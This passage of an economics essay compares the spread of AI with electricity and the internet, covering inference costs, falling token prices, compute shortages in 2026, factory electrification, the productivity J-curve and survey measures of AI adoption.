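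Suppose each kilowatt of capacity costs $100 a year in interest, depreciation and upkeep. At a load factor of 20%, that kilowatt produces 1,752 kilowatt-hours over the year's 8,760 hours, so the fixed cost is $100 / 1,752 = 5.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 50%, it produces 4,380 kilowatt-hours, and the fixed cost falls to 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The early stations sold mainly light, which everybody wants at the same time. If a town uses 1,000 kilowatts for only five hours every evening, its station has a load factor of 21% and a fixed cost of 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Adding a factory that uses 1,000 kilowatts for ten hours in the daytime requires no extra capacity, raises the load factor to 63% and cuts the fixed cost to 1.8 cents. Adding more houses would not help, because their lamps would be on at the same hours and the station would have to expand. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's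 main electricity company from 1892, pursued streetcar lines and factories for this reason and offered them low rates.

Communication networks can be just as expensive to build, but using them costs much less. Another email uses a tiny part of a connection that somebody has already paid for, and a software company spends almost nothing on an additional copy. The early telephone was an exception. When operators connected calls by hand, companies often found that each subscriber cost more to serve in a big city than in a small town. Possible connections grow faster than subscribers do. Shy points out that ten subscribers have 45 possible connections between them and that an eleventh adds ten more.

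### What one more answer costs

AI's costs resemble those of communication technologies in some ways and energy technologies in others. Once a company has trained a model, it can copy it for almost nothing, as with software. New customers connect through phones, computers and internet lines they already have. But every answer occupies chips in a data centre and uses electricity.

Epoch AI modelled how long a rack of 72 Nvidia chips takes to serve users of Kimi K2.6. Language models produce text in tokens, chunks that average somewhat less than a word. For every token, the chips read the whole model from memory, about 500 gigabytes, but one reading can serve many users at once. In an idealised version of the calculation, a 1,000-token answer takes 868 milliseconds of reading however many users there are, plus about half a millisecond per user. Serving one user therefore takes about 869 milliseconds,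 while serving 870 at once takes about 1.3 seconds, or 1.5 milliseconds each.

Renting the rack costs about 22 cents a second at $11 per chip-hour, which is near the middle of the range for recent Nvidia chips in late 2026. The lone user's answer therefore costs about 19 cents, and each of the 870 answers costs about a thirtieth of a cent. A rack of this kind draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs $12 an hour, less than 2% of the rent. Most of the cost of an answer is the fixed cost of the chips, so idle chips are as much of a problem for an AI company as an idle generator was for Insull.

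The comparison with a power station has limits. Epoch AI found no further gain in efficiency beyond about 870 simultaneous users per rack, so a moderately large company can run its chips about as efficiently as a giant one. AI companies also have more ways than electricity companies to fill quiet hours, such as sending requests to a data centre on another continent or using spare chips for research that isn't urgent. They still have peaks in demand, which Anthropic has tried to flatten by cutting quotas at busy times and rewarding customers who work at other times, as electricity companies have long done with cheap night rates.

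### Falling prices and the case for waiting

Jovanovic and Rousseau compared how far the prices of electricity and computers fell relative to consumer prices. Electricity fell by a factor of about 10 in a series starting in 1903, and computers fell by a factor of about 10,000 in a series starting in 1960. These declines come to about 2% a year for electricity and 21% a year for computers.

They concede that the comparison is somewhat unfair to electricity. The computer figures allow for improvements in the machines, but the electricity figures cover only the price of a kilowatt-hour and leave out improvements in motors and lamps. A kilowatt-hour gave a household far more light in 2000 than in 1903.

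The same problem affects AI, where the rate of price decline depends on whether researchers hold the model's class or its ability constant. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that the price of a token has halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, which is closer to the price of light than to the price of a kilowatt-hour, and finds that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

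| What buyers paid for | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|
| Electricity, per kilowatt-hour, 1903–2000 | 2% |
| Computers, adjusted for quality, 1960–1999 | 21% |
| Mid-tier AI models, per token | 36% |
| Economy AI models, per token | 47% |
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 80–90% |

These prices are for a fixed level of ability. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and spent more tokens reasoning. Customers could buy last year's ability very cheaply or pay more for this year's. The average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September, according to the Ramp figures that Roytburg reported. Part of that fall came from price cuts, including an 80% cut to one of OpenAI's smaller models. The rest came from customers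 switching to cheaper models, as the share of usage going to frontier models fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September.

A fast-falling price can slow a technology's spread, as Jovanovic and Rousseau suggested of computers, because buyers can save money by waiting. If the price of a $2,000 machine falls 21% a year, a firm that waits a year saves $420 but loses a year's use of the machine. Ignoring interest, it should buy now only if that year's use is worth more than $420. If the price fell 2% a year, the threshold would be $40.

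This argument matters little for most AI users. They pay by the month or by the token, so they can use AI today and still pay the lower price next year. But it applies to anyone who has to spend a lot up front. Suppose an insurer could rebuild its claims department around today's models for $500,000, and expects better models to halve that cost within a year. It should wait unless a year's use of the new system would be worth more than $250,000. Buyers of chips face a similar choice each time Nvidia is about to release a faster generation.

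### Shortage and surplus in 2026

For much of 2026, AI companies could not serve everyone who wanted their products. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* described how Anthropic told subscribers in the spring that they would use up their limits faster at peak hours. OpenAI was closing its video generator, Sora, while its coding assistant had grown to four million developers a week. In June, *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Google had capped Meta's use of its models because it lacked capacity, and that Meta had told staff to save tokens. Telephone companies can also run short of lines, but Google's cap applied even to Meta, one of the richest companies in the world.

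In its May newsletter, Epoch AI tried to measure the imbalance. It estimated that Nvidia's main recent chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending mostly on how much text users submitted with each request. Its estimates of demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Those ranges overlap too much to show whether there was a shortage, but demand appeared to be growing faster than capacity, at about tenfold a year compared with 3.4-fold.

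More efficient algorithms could close that gap. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year for a given level of performance, and 3.4 × 3 is about 10. The industry could therefore roughly keep up with demand as long as users were content with the quality they already had. A shortage would then mainly affect the newest and largest models. Epoch AI expected this, forecasting that access to those models would become more expensive and that everyday users would move to smaller ones. The predicted price rise had not happened by September, when Ramp's figures showed a falling average price. Hardware may also be improving faster than the May estimate assumed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a later Epoch AI analysis, found that capacity to run agents had grown nearly twice as much as raw computing power.

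By November some chip owners were struggling to rent out their chips. SpaceX, which rents Nvidia chips to other AI companies, cut its prices for smaller customers by 20% to 35%, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that AI start-ups were also quietly looking for tenants. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* reported that in the same month the Chinese company DeepSeek put daily limits on free users, citing insufficient computing power.

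The word "glut" overstates what happened in November. Rents for one common Nvidia chip had dropped about 9% from their peak early that month but were still 48% higher than in late August. Chips are also not interchangeable the way kilowatts are. A start-up's older servers in the United States are no help to DeepSeek, because American export rules restrict the chips that Chinese companies can use, and they are of little use to a lab that needs the newest hardware for its largest model. The market can therefore have idle chips and long queues at once, and a forecast of either permanent scarcity or permanent plenty would have been wrong within the year.

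Electricity affects AI mainly by delaying its expansion. In its 2025 report on energy and AI, the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, some 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 by 2030. Both are modest shares, but data centres cluster in a few places and are built quickly. The agency estimates that a company can have a data centre running in two or three years, while a new transmission line takes four to eight in advanced economies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tripled its data-centre power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025. Few grids can grow nearly that fast, so companies with the chips and money to expand may still have to wait for a grid connection.

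The telephone and the radio never depended this heavily on power supplies, and email and web pages need little computing per user. In this respect AI is much closer to energy technologies, although its limits have so far led to quotas, queues and switches to smaller models, not a sustained rise in price.

### Selling intelligence by the meter

At a BlackRock infrastructure conference in March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that intelligence would become a utility like electricity or water, which people would buy "from us on a meter" (Gizmodo, *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*). He said the main business of model providers would be selling tokens.

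He was right that flat-rate pricing fits AI badly. A software company can charge everyone the same because heavy users cost it little more than light ones, but heavy AI users tie up chips. The most AI-intensive 1% of firms in Ramp's data account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, and spend around $7,200 per employee per month. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic stopped some outside tools from using its flat-rate subscriptions, and by the summer YipitData (2026) had noticed some companies starting to charge by the token instead of by the seat.

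AI use is metered like electricity, but a token, unlike a kilowatt-hour, is not the same whoever supplies it. Customers can't compare suppliers by price alone, because one model may need ten times as many tokens as another to solve the same problem, or may fail to solve it at all. In September 2026 businesses were paying Anthropic an average of 90 cents per million tokens and OpenAI 48 cents, and many paid the higher price anyway. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, saw Anthropic's advantage shrinking and thought tokens were becoming more like a commodity. If he is right, AI companies may end up with little control over their prices, like other suppliers of identical goods.

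Electric utilities avoided that problem because they owned the only wire to each house, and governments regulated their prices in return. AI companies have no such control over access to their customers. A business can switch suppliers by changing a setting, or run an open-weight model on rented chips without paying a model developer. But only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform used open or Chinese models in September 2026, so for most the alternative to one big American lab was another.

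OpenAI does not seem committed to charging by the token. Six months after Altman's speech, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told an investor conference that she would love to get away from counting tokens and charge business customers for completed work. This would be like an electricity company charging for hours of light instead of kilowatt-hours. Customers would no longer care how many tokens a task took, and OpenAI would bear the cost of failed attempts and keep the savings from more efficient models. It would also have to agree with each customer on what counts as completed, which is easy for a software fix that must pass a set of tests and much harder for a legal opinion or a business plan.

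## The redesign of work that each technology needed

A firm that can easily afford a new technology may still gain little from it until the firm changes how its people work. Economists use the word complement for anything else a technology needs before it brings much benefit, such as skills, wiring, a new building or new rules about who decides what. American factories took about forty years to work out the complements of the electric motor.

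### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machinery. It turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) reconstructs this system from the writings of engineers who worked with it. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and turning them used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. When a shaft broke, a whole room could stop work.

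Steam engines had fitted into this system easily. Factories that switched from water wheels to steam kept their shafts and belts, and Devine found no redesign comparable to the one electricity later brought. So not every energy technology needs work to be redesigned.

Manufacturers probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883, and for about a decade most just put a motor where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The main advantage was that the power could come from elsewhere, in this case a dam upriver. Small workshops also gained, because small steam engines wasted fuel, but large plants could still run more cheaply on steam.

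In the 1890s some firms began using group drive, in which each group of machines had a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting, and could stop one department without stopping the rest. Workshops also no longer had to line up with the engine. The Keating Wheel Company built a factory in 1897 with shops in six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been awkward to reach with belts from one central shaft.

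Unit drive went further and gave each machine its own motor, with no overhead shafts. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against it for any but the largest machines, because the machines in a group rarely all need full power at once. A shared motor only has to meet their average load, plus a margin, while a separate motor has to meet its own machine's peak. Together, the motors for unit drive often had five to seven times the capacity of a shared motor doing the same work. A General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926, though by then unit drive was becoming the most common method.

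| Year | Electric motors' share of machine-driving capacity | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors spread about as much between 1909 and 1919 as between 1919 and 1929, but output per hour rose only 12% in the 1910s and 72% in the 1920s. If these gains had come simply from replacing steam with electricity, they should have been much more similar in the two decades.

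### Why the gain came from the layout

Power was too small a part of a factory's costs for cheaper power to matter much. According to Devine, fuel or purchased electricity made up between 0.5% and 3% of the cost of making a product, and group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. If a product costs $100 to make and $3 of that is energy, cutting the energy bill by a quarter saves 75 cents.

In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that manufacturers who switched to electric drive often got 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. A 25% increase in output would cut the labour and capital cost of each product from $47 to $37.60. That $9.40 saving is more than twelve times the energy saving.

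The extra output came from changes that overhead shafts had prevented. Owners could place machines in the order of the work, so parts travelled shorter distances. With the ceiling clear, cranes could carry heavy pieces anywhere in the building. Belts no longer slipped, so machines ran at a steady speed, and a worker could change that speed without leaving the job to move a belt. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the shafts. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that factories could now have a single storey and lighter walls, because the building no longer had to hold up the shafting. A firm could also rearrange one department without shutting down the others.

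Crocker's figures came from manufacturers who had chosen to electrify, so they probably overstate what a typical factory gained. But statistics for manufacturing as a whole point the same way. David and Wright report that for about three decades output grew less than 1% a year faster than inputs of labour and capital, then more than 5% a year faster from 1919 to 1929. Productivity growth picked up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) restates an argument David first made in 1990, that the cause was unit drive, in which each tool has its own motor. He had found a strong association across industries between the surge and the spread of these motors.

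*Gains from factory electrification* (2025) also provides evidence from individual factories, using North Carolina records from between 1905 and 1926. Factories that were already productive may have found it easier to electrify, which would make the gains from electricity look larger than they were. To allow for this, the study follows the same textile mills over time, and it still reports large gains.

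The labour market changed in the 1920s while factories were electrifying. The First World War had interrupted mass immigration from Europe, and Congress then closed it off by law. Soon after 1920, the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright conclude that the changes in electricity and labour together caused the surge in productivity. Anyone who expects AI to repeat the 1920s is therefore assuming that wages will rise sharply and that work will be redesigned.

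### Why the redesign took a generation

Most owners already had a factory that worked. Suppose an old plant makes goods for $80 each, not counting the building and machines, which the owner paid for long ago. An electric plant would make them for $65 each, plus $25 each for a new building and machines. Switching would raise the owner's cost from $80 to $90, so the owner waits until the old plant wears out. A newcomer, who has to pay for a building and machines either way, would choose electricity.

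David and Wright think this was the main reason for the slow adoption before the 1920s, when an investment boom led firms to build many new plants. Some owners waited much longer. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that ran its machines from a motor-driven line shaft until 1962.

Factory owners also depended on changes in other industries. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors. Electricity supply was another obstacle, because small firms often couldn't afford to generate their own, as factories did for 64% of their motor capacity in 1909. By 1919 factories bought the power for 57% of motor capacity, helped by a large fall in utility rates after about 1914.

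Utilities sometimes supplied the expertise too. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free, because a badly planned conversion did not raise output. Even so, *Gains from factory electrification* reports that many North Carolina manufacturers did not electrify because of a lack of finance and infrastructure.

### The internet's fast and slow layers

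An office could start using email without rebuilding anything, but some other internet uses needed nearly as much planning as a new factory. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2003), in *How did Location Affect Adoption of the Commercial Internet?*, analysed survey data from the end of 2000 on 86,879 American workplaces with more than 100 employees, about half of all workplaces that size. They separated simple uses, such as email and browsing, from complex ones, which changed a firm's internal operations or created new services and usually required technical support.

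Forman and colleagues tested two theories about location. One was that the internet mainly made up for distance, so firms in remote places should have wanted it most. The other was that adopting it mainly took expertise, so big cities should have led because they have more specialists to hire and more firms to learn from. The researchers controlled for industry, since the industries that rely most on computers tend to cluster in cities. In effect, they estimated how a workplace's chances of adopting the internet would change if it moved from Chicago to Peoria, an example from the San Francisco Fed's *City or Country*.

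Each theory fit a different kind of use. Simple uses were, if anything, slightly more common outside big cities, while complex uses were more common in larger, denser cities. Agrawal and colleagues discuss a finer breakdown of the same data, which also separates uses that connect a workplace to outsiders from uses that connect its own staff.

| | Links staff within a workplace | Links a workplace to outsiders |
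|---|---|---|
| Needs little expertise | Internal web pages: no consistent difference | Email and browsing: more common outside big cities |
| Needs a lot of expertise | Company-wide planning and customer databases: more common in big cities | Online trade with firms and customers: no consistent difference |

Remote firms gained more from reaching outsiders, and urban firms found expertise more easily. These advantages seem to have roughly cancelled out for online trade. The survey covers a single date and leaves out small businesses, so it shows who was ahead in 2000 but not how fast each use spread.

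Complex uses were also riskier. In research cited by Agrawal and colleagues, larger hospitals and those in cities with many health-technology workers were more likely to cut their costs after adopting electronic medical records, though this took several years. Hospitals without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years after adoption.

So a single technology can have a fast layer, which people can use as it is, and a slow layer, which brings benefits only after a redesign. Electricity also had both. A family could use an electric lamp much as it had used an oil lamp, but unit drive worked best in a new kind of factory. The popular contrast between slow electricity and the fast internet therefore compares electricity's slow layer with the internet's fast one.

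### The productivity J-curve

Slow redesign also distorts the productivity statistics. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David attributes this to firms starting with whatever was easiest to organise. Many bought personal computers and used them as terminals for their old mainframes, much as mill owners had used electric motors to turn their old shafts.

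Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, offer a further explanation that applies to any technology needing a lot of co-invention. A firm's accountants record the machines it buys as an asset, but when its staff spend a year redesigning processes and learning the new ones, the accountants record their wages as a cost and usually don't record the new processes.

Suppose 100 workers make 100 units of output a year. For two years the firm takes ten of them off production to redesign the work, and output falls to 90 units a year. Then the ten return to production, and the 100 workers make 115 units a year.

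| | Before | During the redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that statisticians count | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Output including the redesign itself | 100 | 100 | 115 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 28%, but the firm never became less productive. During the redesign it was making 90 units of goods and 10 units' worth of new process each year. The jump also overstates the gain, because the 115 units come from 100 workers plus an asset that took 20 units of output to build. If such an asset normally earns 20% a year, then 4 of the extra 15 units are a return on the investment and only 11 are a gain in productivity. The error is therefore negative at first and positive later, which gives the J shape. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect the error to disappear in the long run, once firms are investing at a steady rate.

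Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the unrecorded investment from share prices. If each extra dollar of computers is associated with, say, three dollars of extra market value, they attribute much of the other two dollars to the training, software and reorganisation that came with the computers. In the journal version of their paper (2021), they calculated that the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure if such investments were counted. In their working paper, the gap at the end of 2004 was 11.3%. By this method, official statistics understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates.

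The method relies on share prices. Investors may value a company highly because it has few competitors, or because they are too optimistic, and the calculation could count either as hidden investment. There are also other explanations for a slow start. Jovanovic and Rousseau point out that American productivity growth had been declining for more than a decade before the microprocessor appeared in 1971, so computers can't have started the slowdown. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy.

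The J-curve complicates forecasts of AI's effects. Kishtainy judged in late 2025 that AI had contributed only modestly to productivity, and noted that people were already calling this a paradox. The J-curve predicts small gains at first, but a technology that never delivers much would also start that way, so productivity figures alone can't distinguish the two cases. Evidence that firms are redesigning their work would be more useful.

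### A better prediction that a hospital might not use

Some complements are agreements between people who make different decisions. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer built from the records of 246,265 emergency visits at a large hospital. It predicted heart attacks substantially better than the doctors.

A doctor who suspects a heart attack can send the patient home, order a stress test for about $4,000, or go straight to cardiac catheterisation for about $28,000. In catheterisation, a cardiologist inserts an instrument into the coronary arteries and can treat a blockage in the same procedure. The stress test is less invasive, but patients who test positive still need catheterisation. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the stress test misses 5% of heart attacks and gives a false alarm for 20% of patients who aren't having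 one.

They then assign payoffs to the doctor, who also represents the patient, and to the hospital's administrator. The doctor values a healthy patient at $150,000 and subtracts the cost of tests. The administrator earns $20,000 from each heart attack the hospital detects, and loses $800 on a stress test and $1,500 on an unnecessary catheterisation. These numbers are rough and illustrative. The best option for each person at each level of risk is in bold.

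| Predicted risk | Doctor: send home | Doctor: stress test | Doctor: catheterisation | Administrator: send home | Administrator: stress test | Administrator: catheterisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **$148,500** | $140,101 | $122,000 | **$0** | −$892 | −$1,285 |
| 15% | $127,500 | **$135,915** | $122,000 | $0 | **$1,808** | $1,725 |
| 50% | $75,000 | **$125,450** | $122,000 | $0 | $8,557 | **$9,250** |
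| 99% | $1,500 | $110,799 | **$122,000** | $0 | $18,007 | **$19,785** |

The doctor and the administrator agree at 1%, 15% and 99%. At 50%, the doctor prefers a stress test, worth $125,450 against $122,000 for catheterisation, while the administrator prefers catheterisation, worth $9,250 against $8,557 for a stress test.

The doctor and the administrator disagree about every patient whose predicted risk is between about 19% and 62%. If p is the predicted risk, the table's figures for the doctor's stress test follow the formula 140,400 − 29,900p, which stays above 122,000 until p reaches 62%. The administrator's payoffs are 19,285p − 1,085 for the stress test and 21,500p − 1,500 for catheterisation, which are equal at 19%.

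Better prediction can move patients into that range. About 15% of the patients in the original data needed treatment, and if the staff can't tell which ones, everyone gets a stress test and nobody objects. Suppose the AI system estimates a 0.1% risk for 70 of every 100 patients and a 50% risk for the other 30. The staff then send the 70 home but disagree about what to do with the rest.

The administrator could stop offering stress tests, and the doctor would then choose catheterisation over sending those patients home. But Agrawal and colleagues expect doctors to resist and think regulators might get involved. A settlement might require new billing procedures or different liability protection. An administrator who foresaw all this might decide not to adopt the system, which might then never gather enough data to make predictions that everyone agrees on.

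The example explains the disagreement better than it explains why the hospital would give up the AI system. With the same payoffs, sorting the patients this way raises the administrator's profit from $1,808 to about $2,567 per patient, even if doctors keep the stress test. The doctor's payoff also rises, from about $135,900 to $142,500. Removing the test would earn the administrator only about $200 more per patient, so letting doctors keep it seems sensible. The hospital would reject the system only if the conflict cost it more than about $760 per patient.

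Conflicts of interest did slow some firms' adoption of the internet, though. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study of American insurers which found that those vertically integrated with their sales agents adopted it faster. Other insurers had to worry that agents would sell rivals' policies to customers who came through the insurer's online system.

### What holds AI back inside firms

Businesses that build AI into their software mostly hand it whole tasks. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) studied requests that customers' programs sent directly to Anthropic's models. In 77% of these uses, the customer delegated the task and gave at most some feedback, compared with about half of the conversations in Anthropic's chat app.

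That figure shows delegation but not redesign. A program that sends each incoming invoice to a model can sit inside an otherwise unchanged accounts department, just as an electric motor could turn a factory's old shafts. Agrawal and colleagues observe that earlier kinds of AI made banks better at detecting fraud without changing much else about how they worked. They also cite Bresnahan, who argued in 2020 that only technology companies such as Google and Amazon had gained much from AI, because their data and processes were ready for it.

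Data may still be an obstacle. Appel and colleagues found that complex tasks depended on giving the model the right context, and inferred that some firms might first need to spend heavily on modernising their data and gathering information from their staff. An employee of ten years knows which customers get special terms, but a model can use that information only if someone has written it down and given the model access.

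Price seemed to matter much less, since the most common tasks tended to be the more expensive ones. If so, falling token prices may do as little for these firms as cheaper power did for factory owners. But the data cover only Anthropic's customers, so they exclude firms that never started because they found AI too expensive or their records too disorganised.

Checking the work can also limit the gain. Suppose an AI agent takes one minute to process an insurance claim that used to take a clerk half an hour, and a supervisor needs ten minutes to check the result. The insurer saves nearly two-thirds of the time, and a faster agent would save hardly any more.

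The insurer would gain more by deciding which claims to leave unchecked. If ten minutes of the supervisor's time costs $10 and the agent gets 5% of claims wrong, a check that catches every mistake is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $200. If the agent gets 1% wrong, the threshold rises to $1,000. AI has an advantage here over the electric motor, because a more accurate model reduces the checking a firm has to organise, whereas a better motor did not make an old factory's layout any more suitable. Models may eventually do some of the redesign themselves.

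Agents that act, rather than draft, also need permissions. To write a refund letter, an agent needs to read the customer's file. To pay the refund, it needs access to the payment system, a spending limit, a record of its actions and a manager who answers for its mistakes. In a large firm, different departments may control these. Customer service would get the savings, while the security team would get the blame for a breach and the lawyers would handle any claims. Each could reasonably refuse an agent that would benefit the firm as a whole.

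## How far AI has spread by late 2026

According to surveys of workers, about half of American workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, but AI assisted only about 6% of the hours Americans worked. In a survey of firms, about one in five used AI. Much of the disagreement comes from whom researchers asked and how they worded the question. The rest arises because many people use AI, but only for a small part of their working day.

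### What workers report

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming track AI use through the Real-Time Population Survey, which about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 complete online every quarter. Those with jobs answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the share who said yes fell from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 31.0% in late 2024, then rose every quarter to reach 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

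Counting use at home as well, the share of adults using generative AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026, according to a column published by Equitable Growth (2026). Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* also gives 62%, drawing partly on the same survey. It reports that nearly 90% of these users use AI every week but only a quarter use it every day, so about 15% of adults are daily users.

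The respondents come from a commercial panel that answers online surveys for small payments, and they may be keener on AI than average. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that the share of their respondents using ChatGPT closely matched the share in other surveys. One of those surveys recruited people by home address and covered people without internet access, so any bias is probably small.

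The polling company Gallup found a higher figure for use at work, with 52% of workers using AI in their jobs in the second quarter, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). But Gallup counts anyone who uses AI at least a few times a year, as The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) explains. The share for the same quarter falls quickly under stricter definitions of use.

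| Measure, United States, second quarter of 2026 | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI in their job at least a few times a year | 52% | Gallup |
| Workers who say they use generative AI for their job | 45% | Real-Time Population Survey |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39% | Real-Time Population Survey |
| Workers who use AI at least a few times a week | 30% | Gallup |
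| Workers who use AI daily | 15% | Gallup |
| Working hours in which generative AI helped | 6.3% | Real-Time Population Survey |
| Working hours that generative AI saved | 2.2% | Real-Time Population Survey |

The Stanford lab also lists a survey by Hartley and colleagues in which the share of people using generative AI at work fell.

### One question, three wordings

The main source on firms' AI use is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It samples about 1.2 million businesses in six groups, each answering every 12 weeks, according to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). Results come out every two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reprints the recent ones. The Bureau has changed its question about AI twice.

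| Period | What the Census Bureau asked firms about | First result | Last or latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to October 2025 | AI used "in producing goods or services" | 3.7% | 10% |
| November 2025 to early October 2026 | AI used in "any of its business functions" | 17.3% | 24.6% |
| From mid-October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly called AI, in any business function | 24.2% | 25.0% |

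The survey question changed between October and November 2025, so a furniture shop that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in November. The jump from 10% to 17% therefore does not mean that hundreds of thousands of firms took up AI that month.

Anyone who joins the first two series together will therefore overestimate how fast AI is spreading. If every firm could eventually adopt AI, so that the ceiling is 100%, the logistic formula gives these growth rates:

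r under the first wording = (−2.20 + 3.26) / 2.1 ≈ 0.5

r under the second wording = (−1.12 + 1.56) / 0.88 ≈ 0.5

r for the two joined together = (−1.12 + 3.26) / 3.1 ≈ 0.7

Firms adopted AI at about the same rate under both wordings of the survey question, a rate that implies about nine years to go from 10% to 90% of the assumed ceiling. Joining the two series shortens that to about six years, entirely because the questionnaire changed. The ceiling is a guess, as it was for the internet, but joining the series would also distort the estimate if the ceiling were lower.

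The latest change to the Census Bureau's survey question followed an executive order that told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether the new name would confuse respondents. The Bureau also changed the question's examples, which now include generative tools for marketing and coding. Reported AI use fell from 24.6% to 24.2% and then rose to 25.0%, so neither change seems to have made much difference.

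Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison averaged six successive surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% in every size group below 50 employees. Firms with one to four employees were slightly more likely to use it than those with five to nineteen. Industries differ even more. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 39.7% of businesses in the information sector used AI in May 2026, compared with about 14% of retailers.

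### Why surveys of workers and firms disagree

In early 2025, more than a third of workers said they used AI at work, while about 7% of firms did. Some researchers concluded that workers had adopted AI faster than their employers. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), by Bick, Blandin, Deming and two colleagues, attributes most of the gap to the original wording of the Census Bureau's survey question. In Europe, where statisticians ask about each use separately, 21% of the firms that use AI use it in production, compared with 35% for marketing and sales and 31% for organising their business.

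European firms were about five times as likely to use AI for any purpose as for production. If the same relationship held in the United States, the American figure for early 2025 would imply that 34% of firms were using AI for something. When the Census Bureau broadened its question, it found 17%. The St. Louis Fed economists suggest that the remaining gap is partly due to how specific the questions are. The European survey lists eight technologies, such as speech recognition, so a manager who doesn't think of the company's transcription software as AI may still tick the box for speech recognition.

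Even perfectly worded surveys of AI use would disagree, because some count firms, some weight firms by employment, and some count workers. Suppose a town has nine shops with 10 employees each and one insurer with 110. The insurer uses AI and the shops say they don't. A survey of firms would put AI use at 10%, or 55% if it weighted them by employment. If 40 people at the insurer and 20 in the shops use a chatbot for work, a survey of workers would put it at 30%.

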